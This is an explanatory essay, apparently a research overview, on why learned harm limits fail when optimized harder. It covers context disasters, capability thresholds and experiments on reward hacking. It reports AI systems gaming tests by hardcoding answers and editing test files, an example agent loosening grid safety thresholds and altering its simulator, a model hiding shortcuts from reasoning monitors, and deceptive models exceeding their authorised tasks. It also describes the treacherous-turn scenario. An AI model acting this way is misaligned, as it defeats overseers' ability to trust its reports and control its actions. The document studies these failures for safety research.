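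A more practical test is to apply the ordinary remedies and then measure harm among the plans that the planner chooses, using labels kept out of training and selection. People might want a harm rate below 1% for the best of 100 plans. If they know only the average error rate, the inequality requires that rate to be below 0.01% among ordinary permitted plans. To establish this with 95% confidence, they would need to label about 30,000 random permitted plans and find no harmful ones. If they instead label plans that the planner has chosen on separate occasions, 300 with no harm would be enough. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate in advance the point at which further optimization turns harmful, so they want to limit the optimization of general-purpose AI. Labeling chosen plans can show that this point has passed, but this helps only if the first harms are small or people inspect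 plans before the planner carries them out.

The first view would gain strong support if the harm rate among chosen options stayed low as the search grew from 1 to 10 to 10,000 candidates. A test limited to small searches could mislead. Suppose plans use at most one unit of the new solvent and a better learner arrives at the rule $a + 0.9b \le 10$, so that only about 0.5% of the plans it permits are harmful. The best of ten random permitted plans is harmful at most about 5% of the time, but the best of 10,000 is harmful at least 99% of the time. However, the load never exceeds the river's limit by more than 0.1 units, so researchers would need to record the size of each harm as well as the number of harms.

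## When extreme options come within reach

A planner that draws 10,000 plans instead of ten still chooses from the same range, and any missed harm it finds was already in that range. The range can also grow if the factory's supplier offers more of the new solvent next year, or if the planner learns of a third solvent that nobody considered when the inspectors labelled the plans. The same objective and harm concept can then lead to a very different plan.

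### Context disaster

Arbital's *Context disaster* describes this with a formula. Let $\Pi_1$ be the options within the system's reach at time $t$, during development, and $\Pi_2$ the wider set within its reach at a later time $u$. $U$ is again the system's objective and $V$ the programmers' own standard, with 0 as the value of never running the system at all. In a slightly simplified form, the kind of context disaster that Arbital calls "more options, more problems" occurs when

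$$\pi_1 = \underset{\pi \in \Pi_1}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}_t[U \mid \pi], \qquad \pi_2 = \underset{\pi \in \Pi_2}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}_u[U \mid \pi], \qquad \mathbb{E}_t[V \mid \pi_1] > 0 > \mathbb{E}_u[V \mid \pi_2].$$

The objective $U$ has a good optimum on the narrow set of options and a bad one on the wide set, so a system can become harmful when its options expand, even if its goal stays the same.

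Suppose the new solvent is out of stock during development. The best permitted plan then uses ten units of the old solvent, the most the river can take, and everybody is satisfied. Later the factory can buy 50 units of the new solvent, and under the same rule and objective, the best permitted plan puts 60 units into the river. Similarly, a machine that maximizes smiles can make people smile only by doing its work well while it is weak, but turns to drugs and steel fingers once it is more powerful.

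The formula uses the system's own expectations, so it leaves out another kind of context disaster, the treacherous turn. In a treacherous turn, the system already expects an outcome that people would reject, and it behaves well only until they can no longer stop it.

### How an option becomes reachable

A system can reach an option once the system can think of it, understand that it works, and carry it out. The system may gain these abilities at different times, and the option becomes a danger when the system gains the last of them.

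An option can be available for a long time before a system finds it. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), language models played series of text games that contained an exploit, and they kept a memory from one game to the next. Two of the five models never cheated in this set-up. The other three often played several games, winning some and losing others, before they discovered the exploit. After using it once, a model almost always used it again.

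A system may also think of a plan without understanding what it would achieve. A solvent planner that knows of the new solvent, but not how well it cleans, has no reason to order much of it. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) measured a related kind of understanding by testing whether models solving programming tasks could predict what an automatic evaluator would accept and see how this differed from the intended task. A Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters developed little of this understanding and cheated only 8% of the time. In these experiments, visible cheating appeared only once a model showed a measurable understanding of the evaluator.

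Further thought can change a system's choice even if it adds no new options. Arbital gives the example of a system that considers stranger and stranger hypotheses about the universe, until tiny chances of enormous effects dominate its decisions.

A planner can gain the means to carry out extreme options without becoming more intelligent. Its owner may give it a larger budget, a connection to the ordering systems of the company's suppliers or permission to act without approval, and any of these changes can happen in a day.

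People can test the effect of new means by telling a planner in a simulation that it has 50 units of new solvent and seeing what it does. They can't offer it an idea that nobody has had, and they can't easily give a weak system the understanding of a stronger one. Means are also easier to withhold than ideas or understanding.

### Gradual and abrupt changes

In the solvent example, the harm grows steadily. If the factory can buy at most $B$ units of the new solvent, the planner uses all of them and ten units of the old one, so the load on the river is $10 + B$. As $B$ rises from 1 to 50, the load rises from 11 to 60. Anyone who measures the water when $B$ is 1, 2 and 3 will find 11, 12 and 13 units and can predict the load at higher values of $B$.

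Such a warning helps only if people fix the cause. A slightly lower limit on the old solvent hides the problem only while the new solvent is scarce.

Now suppose a planner can choose between an ordinary plan worth 10 and an extreme plan worth 100 if it works and nothing if it fails. If the extreme plan works with probability $p$, its expected value is $100p$, so a maximizer switches to it when $p$ passes 10%. Suppose also that $p$ rises by two percentage points with each new version of the planner, from 1% in the first to 11% in the sixth. The first five versions always choose the ordinary plan and the sixth always chooses the extreme one, so a tester who records only their choices sees no trend before the switch.

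That sixth version would fail 89% of the time, so people might see several failed attempts before one succeeded. But failure may cost the system something, for example because its owners then restrict it. If failure costs $c$ points, the planner switches when

$$p > \frac{10 + c}{100 + c}.$$

With a penalty of 100 points for failure, the threshold is 55%, and with a penalty of 800 it is 90%. A heavier penalty delays the first attempt but makes it more likely to succeed, which leaves people with fewer failures to learn from.

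A planner with some randomness gives earlier warning because it sometimes chooses the extreme plan. Under the softmax rule described earlier, with $T = 1$, the version with $p = 5\%$ would choose that plan about once in 150 tries. Testers would need about 450 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it. They could also ask each version to attempt the extreme plan in a safe setting and measure $p$ directly. This would show the steady rise in $p$ that isn't visible in the planner's choices, provided the testers know which plan to ask for.

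Success rates can jump too. If a plan has 50 steps and every one has to work, a system that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the plan about 0.5% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds about 60% of the time, and at 99.9% about 95% of the time.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported a jump of this size in December 2026. In its test, Zero Energy, a model tries to break into a simulated company network. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several caveats, including that the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, that nobody was defending the network,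 and that a setup error gave the models a better starting position than intended. The test measured whether the models could break in when asked, so the result is no evidence about whether they would choose to.

Results on other tests of the same generations changed less abruptly. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on attacks against real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, and neither model solved any in the top category. AISI had also recorded partial success on older and less well-defended networks. For example, a version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts on one network and three of ten on another. Averages over many tasks tend to change smoothly even if a model goes from always failing to always succeeding on single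 tasks, so a smooth average does not rule out a sudden change in the one task that matters.

### A theorem about highly capable agents

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy, March 2026) analyzes the far end of this growth, where an agent knows its environment perfectly and finds the best available policy for maximizing a stand-in reward $\hat r$. The designers fixed $\hat r$ before the agent learned about the environment. The true reward is $r^*$.

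Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe as an expected true reward below some threshold $V^\dagger$ that lies between two levels. The higher level, $V_0$, is the best expected true reward from a policy that contains no information about either the environment or the designers' wishes. For example, a robot controlled by a random, untrained network will fall over and lie on the floor, which is useless but harmless. The lower level, $\bar V$, is the best expected true reward from expertly pursuing an objective that contains no such information, with a standard deviation of $\bar\sigma$. A highly capable robot that maximizes a random reward is far more dangerous than the untrained one, because it may rearrange the world into something that looks like noise. Under this definition, only an agent with some competence can cause a catastrophe.

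Theorem 1 concerns the amount of information that $\hat r$ must contain about $r^*$ if the agent is to stay above the threshold. Measured in bits, it is at least

$$\frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; \mathrm{KL}\!\left(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\big\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\right).$$

Here $\mathrm{Bern}(x)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $x$, and the KL term grows with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome. The attainability $p_{\text{att}}$ is the chance, averaged over the possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. Dividing by it makes the bound much larger. Designers who describe one safe outcome will probably find that the agent can't reach it, so they have to keep describing others until the list contains one it can reach.

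The size of the bound depends heavily on attainability. If $V^\dagger$ is 0.5 and $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ is 0.001, the KL term is about 4 bits. If $p_{\text{att}}$ is one in a million, the designers then need at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is far less than the data used to train a language model. If it is one in $10^{18}$, they need about 500 petabytes. Marklund and colleagues expect real cases to be extreme. For an agent that maintains a company's software, an outcome is the whole future record of requests, data and test logs. One record might take terabytes to describe, and the list might need millions or billions of records.

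The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, follow the same distribution, and are unrelated to which outcomes are attainable. Under independence, learning that one outcome is bad gives no information about any other. The solvent example violates this assumption completely, because a single number, $c$, determines which plans are harmful, and about ten bits are enough to choose among its 1,001 candidate values. Theorem 2 relaxes the assumption a little by letting the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not at all between groups, and $p_{\text{att}}$ then refers to whole groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that this need not help, because similar outcomes tend to be reachable or unreachable together. They leave richer kinds of generalisation to later work. Supporters of better learning expect those kinds to solve the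 problem, so the theorem does not refute them.

The result covers what the paper calls consequentialist objectives, which give the same reward to any two plans with the same outcome and so rule out no method of reaching it. In one of the paper's examples, an agent manages the software of an electricity grid, and its reward depends on the number of outages and on passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds to reduce outages and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Both changes increase its reward but make a catastrophic blackout more likely.

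Developers apply a rule about actions, which the paper calls deontological, when they train a system to imitate what people do in each situation. Such a system is scored on its actions, so it can't improve its score by finding a strange new way to reach a result, and the theorem doesn't apply to it. Rules about actions can still permit harm, as $a \le 10$ does. They also limit what people can gain, because a designer who doesn't know how to cure cancer can reward an agent for doing it but can't show the agent the steps.

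A planner with a learned harm concept often combines the two approaches, pairing an objective about outcomes with a test that each plan must pass. If the designers replaced the test with a penalty for the predicted number of dead fish, the whole objective would again be about outcomes, and the theorem would apply, provided its other assumptions held.

Theorem 3, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, concerns less capable agents. The agent now chooses a probability distribution $P$ over policies to maximize

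$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_P[\hat r] - \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P_0),$$

where $P_0$ is an even mixture of the best uninformed policies and $\lambda$ sets how hard the agent optimizes. For any amount of information, however small, there is some stand-in reward containing no more than that amount, and some positive $\lambda$, for which the agent does better than $V_0$. The only further condition is that some of the policies in $P_0$ must have a chance of being truly better than others. Even a poor objective can therefore be useful to a suitably limited agent. But the theorem guarantees only that such a reward and such a $\lambda$ exist. It does not tell developers how to find them, or whether the reward they already have is one of the useful ones.

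Marklund and colleagues acknowledge two gaps between their model and current practice. Developers usually stop training early and then freeze a system's parameters, so the deployed system does not explicitly maximize anything. Developers can also keep revising the objective as they watch the system act, while the theorem assumes they specify it once.

### Capability thresholds in early experiments

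In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) looked for sudden changes of this kind in four simulated environments. They gave agents flawed rewards and varied the agents' capability by changing network size, training length, action precision and observation noise. Five of the nine flawed rewards led to misaligned behaviour, and four showed what the paper calls phase transitions, in which behaviour changed abruptly at some level of capability.

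In the best-known case, an agent controlled a car merging onto a busy highway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Agents with smaller networks merged into the traffic, which slowed the other cars a little. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. Suppose 20 cars all travel at 50 miles an hour after a merge. If one car waits on the ramp and the other 19 travel at 60, the average speed rises to 57, even though the waiting car never completes its journey.

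Pan and colleagues concluded that such changes can come with little warning and that extrapolating from weaker agents is not enough to predict them. However, more capability did no harm with one of the flawed rewards in the Atari game Riverraid.

### Exploitation in recent models

In some later measurements on language models, exploitation rises with capability, while in others it falls. Most concern programming, where a model can pass automatic tests without doing what the user wanted.

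*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models tasks whose tests conflicted with the instructions, so no honest solution could pass. More capable models generally cheated more. GPT-5, the best performer of the models tested, cheated on 54% of the tasks in one set. But the newer Claude models, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, cheated less than Sonnet 3.7.

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave models 154 hard programming problems and left the test files where the models could read and edit them. They found no significant overall trend in cheating over time, but among Anthropic's reasoning models, cheating declined as capability rose. They warn that the decline may reflect their fixed set of problems, because models may cheat on harder problems instead.

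Their data support that concern. In nine of the problems, the tests rejected some arguably correct answers, so an honest attempt could easily fail. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, wrote the expected answers directly into its code on four of these nine problems, but on only one of the other 145. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4, did so on three of the nine and three of the other 145.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found the clearest decline. Agents were asked to build 30 pieces of software, from a small data parser to an entire operating-system kernel. They could see tests of individual features, such as joining tables or grouping records in a database. Hidden tests checked whether those features worked together, as the instructions required. The paper treats the gap between the two pass rates as a measure of exploitation. Every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, and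 stronger models had smaller gaps, though none reached zero.

The gap also grew with program length, with the 90th-percentile gap rising by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase. The largest gap was 21 points on programs under 10,000 lines, but on some over 25,000 lines it was 100, which means the software passed every visible test and none of the hidden ones. More searching did not reliably help, and in several set-ups it made the worst cases worse. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. A gap can also arise without cheating, when a weak model tries to make the features work together and fails. Such failures would contribute to the gap's decline with capability even if the models were equally prone to cheat.

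These results fit together if greater capability makes it easier both to find exploits and to succeed honestly. Honest success is impossible on the tasks in *ImpossibleBench*, so capability helps only with finding exploits, and stronger models generally cheat more. On ordinary tasks, a strong model often doesn't need to cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work with a similar explanation, in which whether an agent cheats depends on how complex the exploit is compared with the honest solution and on how well the agent can search.

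Training also matters. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found an exploit rate of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, which is the same model with additional reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such evaluations, does not infer a general effect of scale from comparisons between models, because the models differ in training, prompting and design as well as size. Newer models do not always do better outside these benchmarks. AISI reported in September 2026 that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that others depend on) more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

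The encouraging results also come from tasks with a maximum score. An agent that writes a correct program passes every test, and cheating can't improve on that. In the solvent example, the best harmful plan always scores higher than the best harmless one, so a planner can still gain from harm however capable it becomes. A decline in cheating on programming tests is therefore weak evidence about tasks in which a system can always do better, such as cutting costs or winning customers.

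### Whether early tests give usable warning

Developers could try to avoid a context disaster by testing a system while it is weak. John Danaher put forward the objection to predictions of catastrophe that rigorous tests in a constrained environment should establish that an AI is safe before anybody releases it. Arbital responds with an analogy to drawing from two barrels. Random draws from one barrel give statistical guarantees about later draws from the same barrel, but not about draws from a different one. They may still be informative if the barrels are similar, so the dispute is about how similar a weak system with few options is to a strong system with many.

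Yudkowsky's reply to Danaher was about deception. His example was a con man who hopes to steal ten billion dollars and will hand over five-dollar bills the day before. Neither the solvent planner nor the planner with the extreme plan is deceiving anybody. Tests of the solvent planner with one or two units of new solvent are informative about what it will do with 50, but the first five versions of the planner with the extreme plan would pass every test of behaviour.

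In an essay on giving AI systems safe motivations, Carlsmith calls the central difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". To test directly whether an AI would reject an option that could let it escape human control, people have to give it that option. If it accepts, they may not get a second try. Each later move to a new set of dangerous options is another first try, although success with one set is some evidence about the next.

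Carlsmith does not think this makes the task hopeless. He is confident that his best friend would not kill him if given the chance, although his friend has never had one. Engineers also landed people on the moon on the first safety-critical attempt.

The comparison with the moon landing fits some failures better than others. Engineers could test engines, suits and computers separately, and they knew the physics that connected them. There is no comparably reliable theory of how an AI system's behaviour in one situation carries over to another. Carlsmith says developing one is the main scientific task.

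He gives an example of how early tests could help. Suppose an AI can press a button that would give it more computing power and make almost any task easier. Its developers train it not to press the button, but during training they never let it talk to fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. They can also keep it from talking to fans of three other teams, then check whether it leaves the button alone when it first meets each group. If it does, they have little reason to expect trouble with Dolphins fans. This assumes that the AI behaves well during training and isn't trying to mislead its developers.

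The inference works because groups of fans are much alike. Carlsmith concedes that the step from safe options to dangerous ones may be unlike any step developers can study safely, and he suspects that some uncertainty will always remain. Pan and colleagues' highway example shows how this can happen on a small scale. A researcher who tested several small networks, each slightly larger than the last, would have seen ordinary merging every time.

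Carlsmith also distinguishes between new options and new capabilities. A kind and honest person who gets the chance to rob you has a new option, but if you first give that person an intelligence-enhancing drug, you have also changed their capabilities. He expects added capability to change a mind in deeper and less predictable ways. Developers should therefore try to increase a system's capabilities while keeping dangerous options out of its reach, test the improved system thoroughly, and only then allow it more options. This becomes harder as systems improve, because a sufficiently capable system creates options for itself. For example, a system that is very good at persuasion may be dangerous in any long conversation, which leaves fewer situations where people can test it safely.

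Carlsmith thinks some pessimists set the standard too high when they imagine a weak AI that has to stay safe through an unlimited series of self-improvements. If escaping from its developers and improving itself without permission is a dangerous option, the AI that has to refuse it is the initial one, which is much weaker than its successors would be. Each later generation can face its own tests, and a safe earlier generation can help with them.

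Developers may also get a warning before a system acts, by measuring what it understands. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, models that did not understand their evaluator hardly ever cheated. Good understanding was a less reliable sign that a model would cheat, because safety training could partly suppress cheating in models that had it. Developers can therefore use this kind of measurement to learn when an exploit has come within reach, but they need other evidence about whether the model will use it.

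For the factory, Carlsmith's advice would mean testing each new planner in a closed tank, with 50 units of new solvent available, before letting it order any. People would immediately see a load of 60 units in the tank and could correct the rule before it harmed any fish. The test would be less useful against a plan that involves something the tank lacks, such as a second factory upstream or a buyer for the waste. People would have to think of those possibilities to add them to the test, and a more capable planner might think of them first.

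## What experiments and current systems show

Engineers have run experiments much like the example of the factory's closed tank. An optimizer picks the best design that a learned model accepts, and a simulator then checks that design. These experiments are the most direct evidence on the argument about edges because they combine a learned limit, a search for high scores and an independent test of the result. Most studies of language models lack at least one of these.

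### How often the chosen design breaks the limit

In *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026) simulated three systems: a reactor required to produce enough benzene, a chemical plant required to produce enough of its product, and a water network required to maintain the pressure at every junction. For each system, they trained a model of the requirement and gave the optimizer 200 objectives, then repeated this with five random seeds. They also tried a conformal safety margin, set to cover about 90% of random designs.

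| System | Chosen designs that broke the true limit, no margin | With the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor | 48.8% | 48.5% |
| Chemical plant | 36.6% | 35.2% |
| Water network | 50.7% | 48.5% |

The margin worked as intended on random designs, covering between 89% and 94% of them. But it prevented very few violations among the chosen designs, and in six of the 15 runs it led to more violations than having no margin.

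As the river example showed, a planner that goes right up to an unbiased estimate of a limit crosses the true limit half the time, so any method of picking designs close to the boundary might produce a violation rate near one half. To check whether the optimizer did worse than that, Thind and colleagues compared the chosen designs for the reactor and the plant with random designs equally close to the boundary. In almost all of 30 runs, the margin covered a smaller share of the chosen designs than of the random ones, by 12 to 70 percentage points. In the worst run, it covered 17% of the chosen designs.

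They then changed the objective so that it pulled the optimizer towards a safe design. With the strongest pull, the margin covered every chosen design in 28 of the 30 runs, which is good evidence that the search caused much of the problem. However, the violation rates do not measure how serious the violations were, since a junction slightly below the minimum pressure counts as much as one with almost no water.

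Thind and colleagues also proved that good coverage of random designs puts no limit on the violation rate among chosen ones. Their example closely resembles the solvent rule. The true limit is $u + v \le 1$, but the model ignores $u$ and requires only $v \le 1$, minus a margin. Every objective favours a large $v$, and a violation occurs exactly when the objective also favours a large $u$. The violation rate is therefore the share of objectives that favour a large $u$, which can be anything from 0% to 100%. This fits the fifth premise of the argument about edges, that some missed harms score higher than any harmless option.

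### What reduced the violations

The most reliable remedy was to test the designs that the optimizer chose. Thind and colleagues wanted a violation rate of no more than 12%, so they solved 300 new problems with each candidate margin, checked every answer in the simulator, and accepted the margin only if at most 19 answers broke the limit. When they tested 30 of these margins on further problems, the 22 they had accepted had violation rates of at most 5%, and the eight they had rejected had rates between 13% and 20%. The method can require 1,800 simulator runs to choose and check one margin, and its guarantee covers only the same solver and the same mix of objectives.

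These results conflict with those of Ovalle and colleagues, who had earlier reported that their cautious margins kept at least 90% of chosen designs within the true limit, including on the same reactor. Thind and colleagues applied that method at its published setting and found violations in 33% of reactor problems, 34% of plant problems and 44% of water-network problems. They used different predictive models and objectives, so this was not an exact replication. But Ovalle and colleagues had checked their key assumption partly on 1,000 random designs, which could not reveal errors that appear only when an optimizer chooses the design.

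Thind and colleagues fitted a correction to errors at chosen designs, which cut violation rates to 7%, 8% and 10% with the same average loss on the objective. When they retrained the earlier method's uncertainty estimate with the same extra data, violations fell to 12% on the reactor but only to 43% on the water network, so labels from the designs where a search ends up do not help every method equally.

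Simply being more cautious, by aiming to cover 99% of random designs instead of 90%, made one type of model safe enough at the chosen designs but worsened the objective by 20% to 26%. A neural network still fell short of the target.

### When the predicted failure did not appear

Missing labels can make a safety model too cautious rather than too permissive. In *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026), a simulated agent had to reach a goal without entering a forbidden disk. One version of its safety model had labels for only half the area, which left out the goal and part of the disk. The model wrongly classified safe places as dangerous, and the agent stopped short of the goal. The agent broke the limits when its planner was wrong about speed by 80%, even though it had perfect information about the limits. An accurate concept of harm can therefore fail to prevent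 harm if the system mispredicts what its plan will do.

A stronger planner also does not always exploit errors more. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared planners that sample possible plans with planners that improve a plan step by step using gradients. All of them overestimated their reward, by about 2 points on the paper's scale. The purely gradient-based planner overestimated the most at longer planning horizons, but the paper found no evidence that a version combining both methods exploited the model more than sampling did. These errors concerned reward rather than harm, so they are only indirect evidence about missed harms.

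Imprecise training can cause violations even when the limit is correct. The agents in *AutoCost* (2023) had to keep a known cost below a threshold, but their costs fluctuated above and below it. Setting a much stricter threshold eliminated violations under one training algorithm, though performance dropped significantly, and made little difference under another. Experiments with a learned limit need a comparison with a known one, or researchers may attribute a training fault to the learned concept.

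### Drug design

A program that designs molecules has an enormous range to search, and testing what a molecule really does is expensive. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules*, a review of the field, gives an example that closely resembles edge instantiation. Programs that estimate how well a drug will bind to a protein give higher scores to molecules with more points of contact, so a generator may add long, flexible chains. These raise the score but make the molecule harder to synthesize and less able to pass through cell membranes.

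In *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design*, Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues (2025) searched for cancer drugs using three learned predictors: one for activity against the target protein, one for stability in the body and one for passage through membranes. When the search had no limit on distance from the training data, it found high-scoring molecules that looked nothing like known drugs of this type. With limits adjusted separately for each predictor, many of the molecules contained a structure typical of such drugs. This search also found an approved drug, although the team had removed the approved drugs for this target from the training data. The results do not establish how many of the unfamiliar molecules from the unrestricted search would have failed in a laboratory.

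The same difficulty affects experiments that seem more encouraging. *A Dataset for Distilling Knowledge Priors from Literature for Therapeutic Design* (2025) restricted a search to molecules that a classifier rated at least 70% likely to be non-toxic. The best of these scored nearly as well as molecules from an unrestricted search. But the paper used the same classifier to determine which results counted as non-toxic, so a toxic molecule misclassified as non-toxic would have looked like a success.

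*Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* argues that flaws in a score do less damage when chemists use it only to rank molecules they already have than when a generator optimizes for it. A filter used inside a search, such as a learned harm concept, falls between these two cases.

### Harm judges in language-model training

Safe RLHF is a method for training language models that is quite close to the solvent planner. Human preferences provide a reward model $r$ for helpfulness and a separate cost model $c$ for harm. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) explains, training then aims to

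$$\text{maximize } \mathbb{E}[r] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c] \le d,$$

where $d$ is the amount of harm that the developers will tolerate on average.

A limit on average cost can permit rare, severe harms. If 99 answers have a cost of −1 each and one has a cost of 90, the average is −0.09, which meets a limit of zero. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) therefore constrains the whole distribution of costs. Versions that gave extra weight to the highest costs produced less harmful answers to unfamiliar prompts than ordinary Safe RLHF did. But they still rely on the learned cost model, so they cannot penalise a severe harm to which the model assigns a low cost.

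*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) measured how training affects harms that a judge misses. Its main judge, a commercial model called Jev, estimates the probability that an answer is harmful. Before training against it, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 answers that people had labelled harmful and never confidently flagged a harmless one. The researchers then trained two language models, rewarding their answers to harmful prompts according to how safe Jev rated them.

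The amount of harm that the judge confidently missed fell in all 11 runs, but in most runs it became a larger share of the remaining harm. For example, if a model's harmful answers fall from 100 to 30 and the judge's confident misses among them fall from 10 to 6, the model is safer, but the misses have risen from 10% to 20% of its harmful answers.

The result was worse when Lee and colleagues replaced the graded reward with a pass-or-fail one. An answer earned the full reward if Jev estimated the chance of harm at below 50%, and nothing otherwise. The amount of missed harm grew in both runs, which used the same Llama model. This version is more like a permitted region, because it doesn't reward making an answer safer once it has passed, as a graded reward does.

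These training runs did not test direct competition between harm and another objective, an important part of the argument, because the models earned nothing extra for being useful on harmful prompts. The main measurements of harm also came from a second classifier, which may share Jev's blind spots. Llama-Guard-3, another safety classifier, had missed 15 of the 30 cases that Jev originally missed, whereas about three would be expected if their errors were independent. Human auditors later found ten harmful answers that Jev had confidently passed near the end of training, and no other AI judge caught more than one of them. Adding a second judge may therefore provide less protection than its average accuracy suggests.

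### When true quality falls as a learned score rises

Research on learned rewards is less direct evidence, because the learned model is the objective rather than a limit on it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, reports the classic experiment. They used one reward model as a stand-in for human judgement, trained other reward models on its preference labels, and optimized answers against those models. The stand-in's score for the answers at first rose with the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, then levelled off or fell.

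Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much this depends on the number of human comparisons. If the true rewards of different answers are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the greatest possible average gain is

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the second term, more optimization cannot raise the bound.

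Their experiments used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and chose the best of up to 8,192 answers. As the formula predicts, the highest true reward grew roughly with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, so extra comparisons raised it only slowly. If we ignore $p$ and the constants, doubling the highest true reward reachable with 600 comparisons would take $600^4$, or about 130 billion, comparisons. Like the theorem of Marklund and colleagues, the formula assumes that judging one answer reveals nothing about the value of another, so a learner that generalises well could do better.

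Recent training runs show the same rise and fall. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a language model was trained to satisfy written marking criteria for medical answers. Its true score on a separate benchmark peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score it was trained to raise climbed to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the true score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. The decline was largest on questions unlike those in training, which suggests that ordinary distribution shift was part of the cause.

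In *Better Call Reward* (2026), training raised a legal model's score but lowered its accuracy by 43 percentage points. Of 320 test cases, 141 went from right to wrong and only four from wrong to right. The model's answers became longer, with more citations and legal jargon. On a smaller test, accuracy fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, although the KL divergence was still below 0.01.

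Selecting harder on a flawed score does not always lower true quality. Wahi points out that a score that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring answer does no harm. Other work that Wahi cites found that harder selection keeps improving quality under some conditions, while under others quality falls and then recovers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* calls reward hacking an inevitable result of optimizing a compressed version of human aims, while *EvalSafetyGap* treats a gap between score and aim as something to measure in each case. The experiments support the second position. Flawed scores are common, but the damage depends on which flaws the search selects for.

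### Developers' own reports

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes an accident that resembles the nearest-unblocked-strategy problem. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts mistakenly applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. This discouraged the model from discussing shortcuts openly, and taking them without comment was a close substitute. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

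Such a large change is unlikely to be a random error, and unclear instructions do not explain it well either, because it followed a training penalty. But the model need not have planned to hide anything. Training may have made certain sentences less likely without teaching the model that shortcuts were wrong. A factory that fined staff for recording solvent discharges might likewise get fewer records without any fall in discharges. Google cites the case to illustrate why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. The case is strong evidence that penalising the wrong thing can mislead developers, but weak evidence that a model will search for a way round a limit it has learned.

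The evidence from OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to interpret. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company had shelved the model's planned October release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. An agent that goes beyond its task may have taken a near substitute for something forbidden, but it may also have misunderstood the task or never learned that the limit applied.

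Developers could separate these explanations by repeating the task with small changes.

| Explanation | What repeating the task would show |
|---|---|
| Plain error | The substitute is just as common when it brings no advantage |
| Unclear instructions | Clearer wording puts an end to it |
| A limit never learned | The model also does the forbidden thing itself in similar tasks |
| A limit learned too narrowly | The model avoids the forbidden thing but uses the substitute more as its advantage grows |

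Only the last result would closely match the argument about edges. Any of the four explanations could account for a model's trouble staying within authorised tasks, so the news reports about GPT-6.1 Astra show that the model fell short of its developer's standards but not why.

### A direct test

None of these experiments deliberately leaves one cause of harm out of the labels and then varies how hard the system searches. Researchers could do this in a simulator like the water network, because they could check every chosen plan. They would train one harm concept on labels in which every cause of harm varies, and another on the same number of labels in which one cause never appears. A planner would then draw 1, 10, 100 or 10,000 permitted plans and carry out the one with the highest score.

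The test should also vary the objective. In the solvent example, suppose no labelled plan used the new solvent, the learner arrives at the rule $a \le 10$, and the planner can use up to one unit of the new solvent. We can calculate what the test would find if that solvent cleans well (a score of $a + 2b$), does nothing ($a$), or leaves a residue that spoils the cleaning ($a - 2b$).

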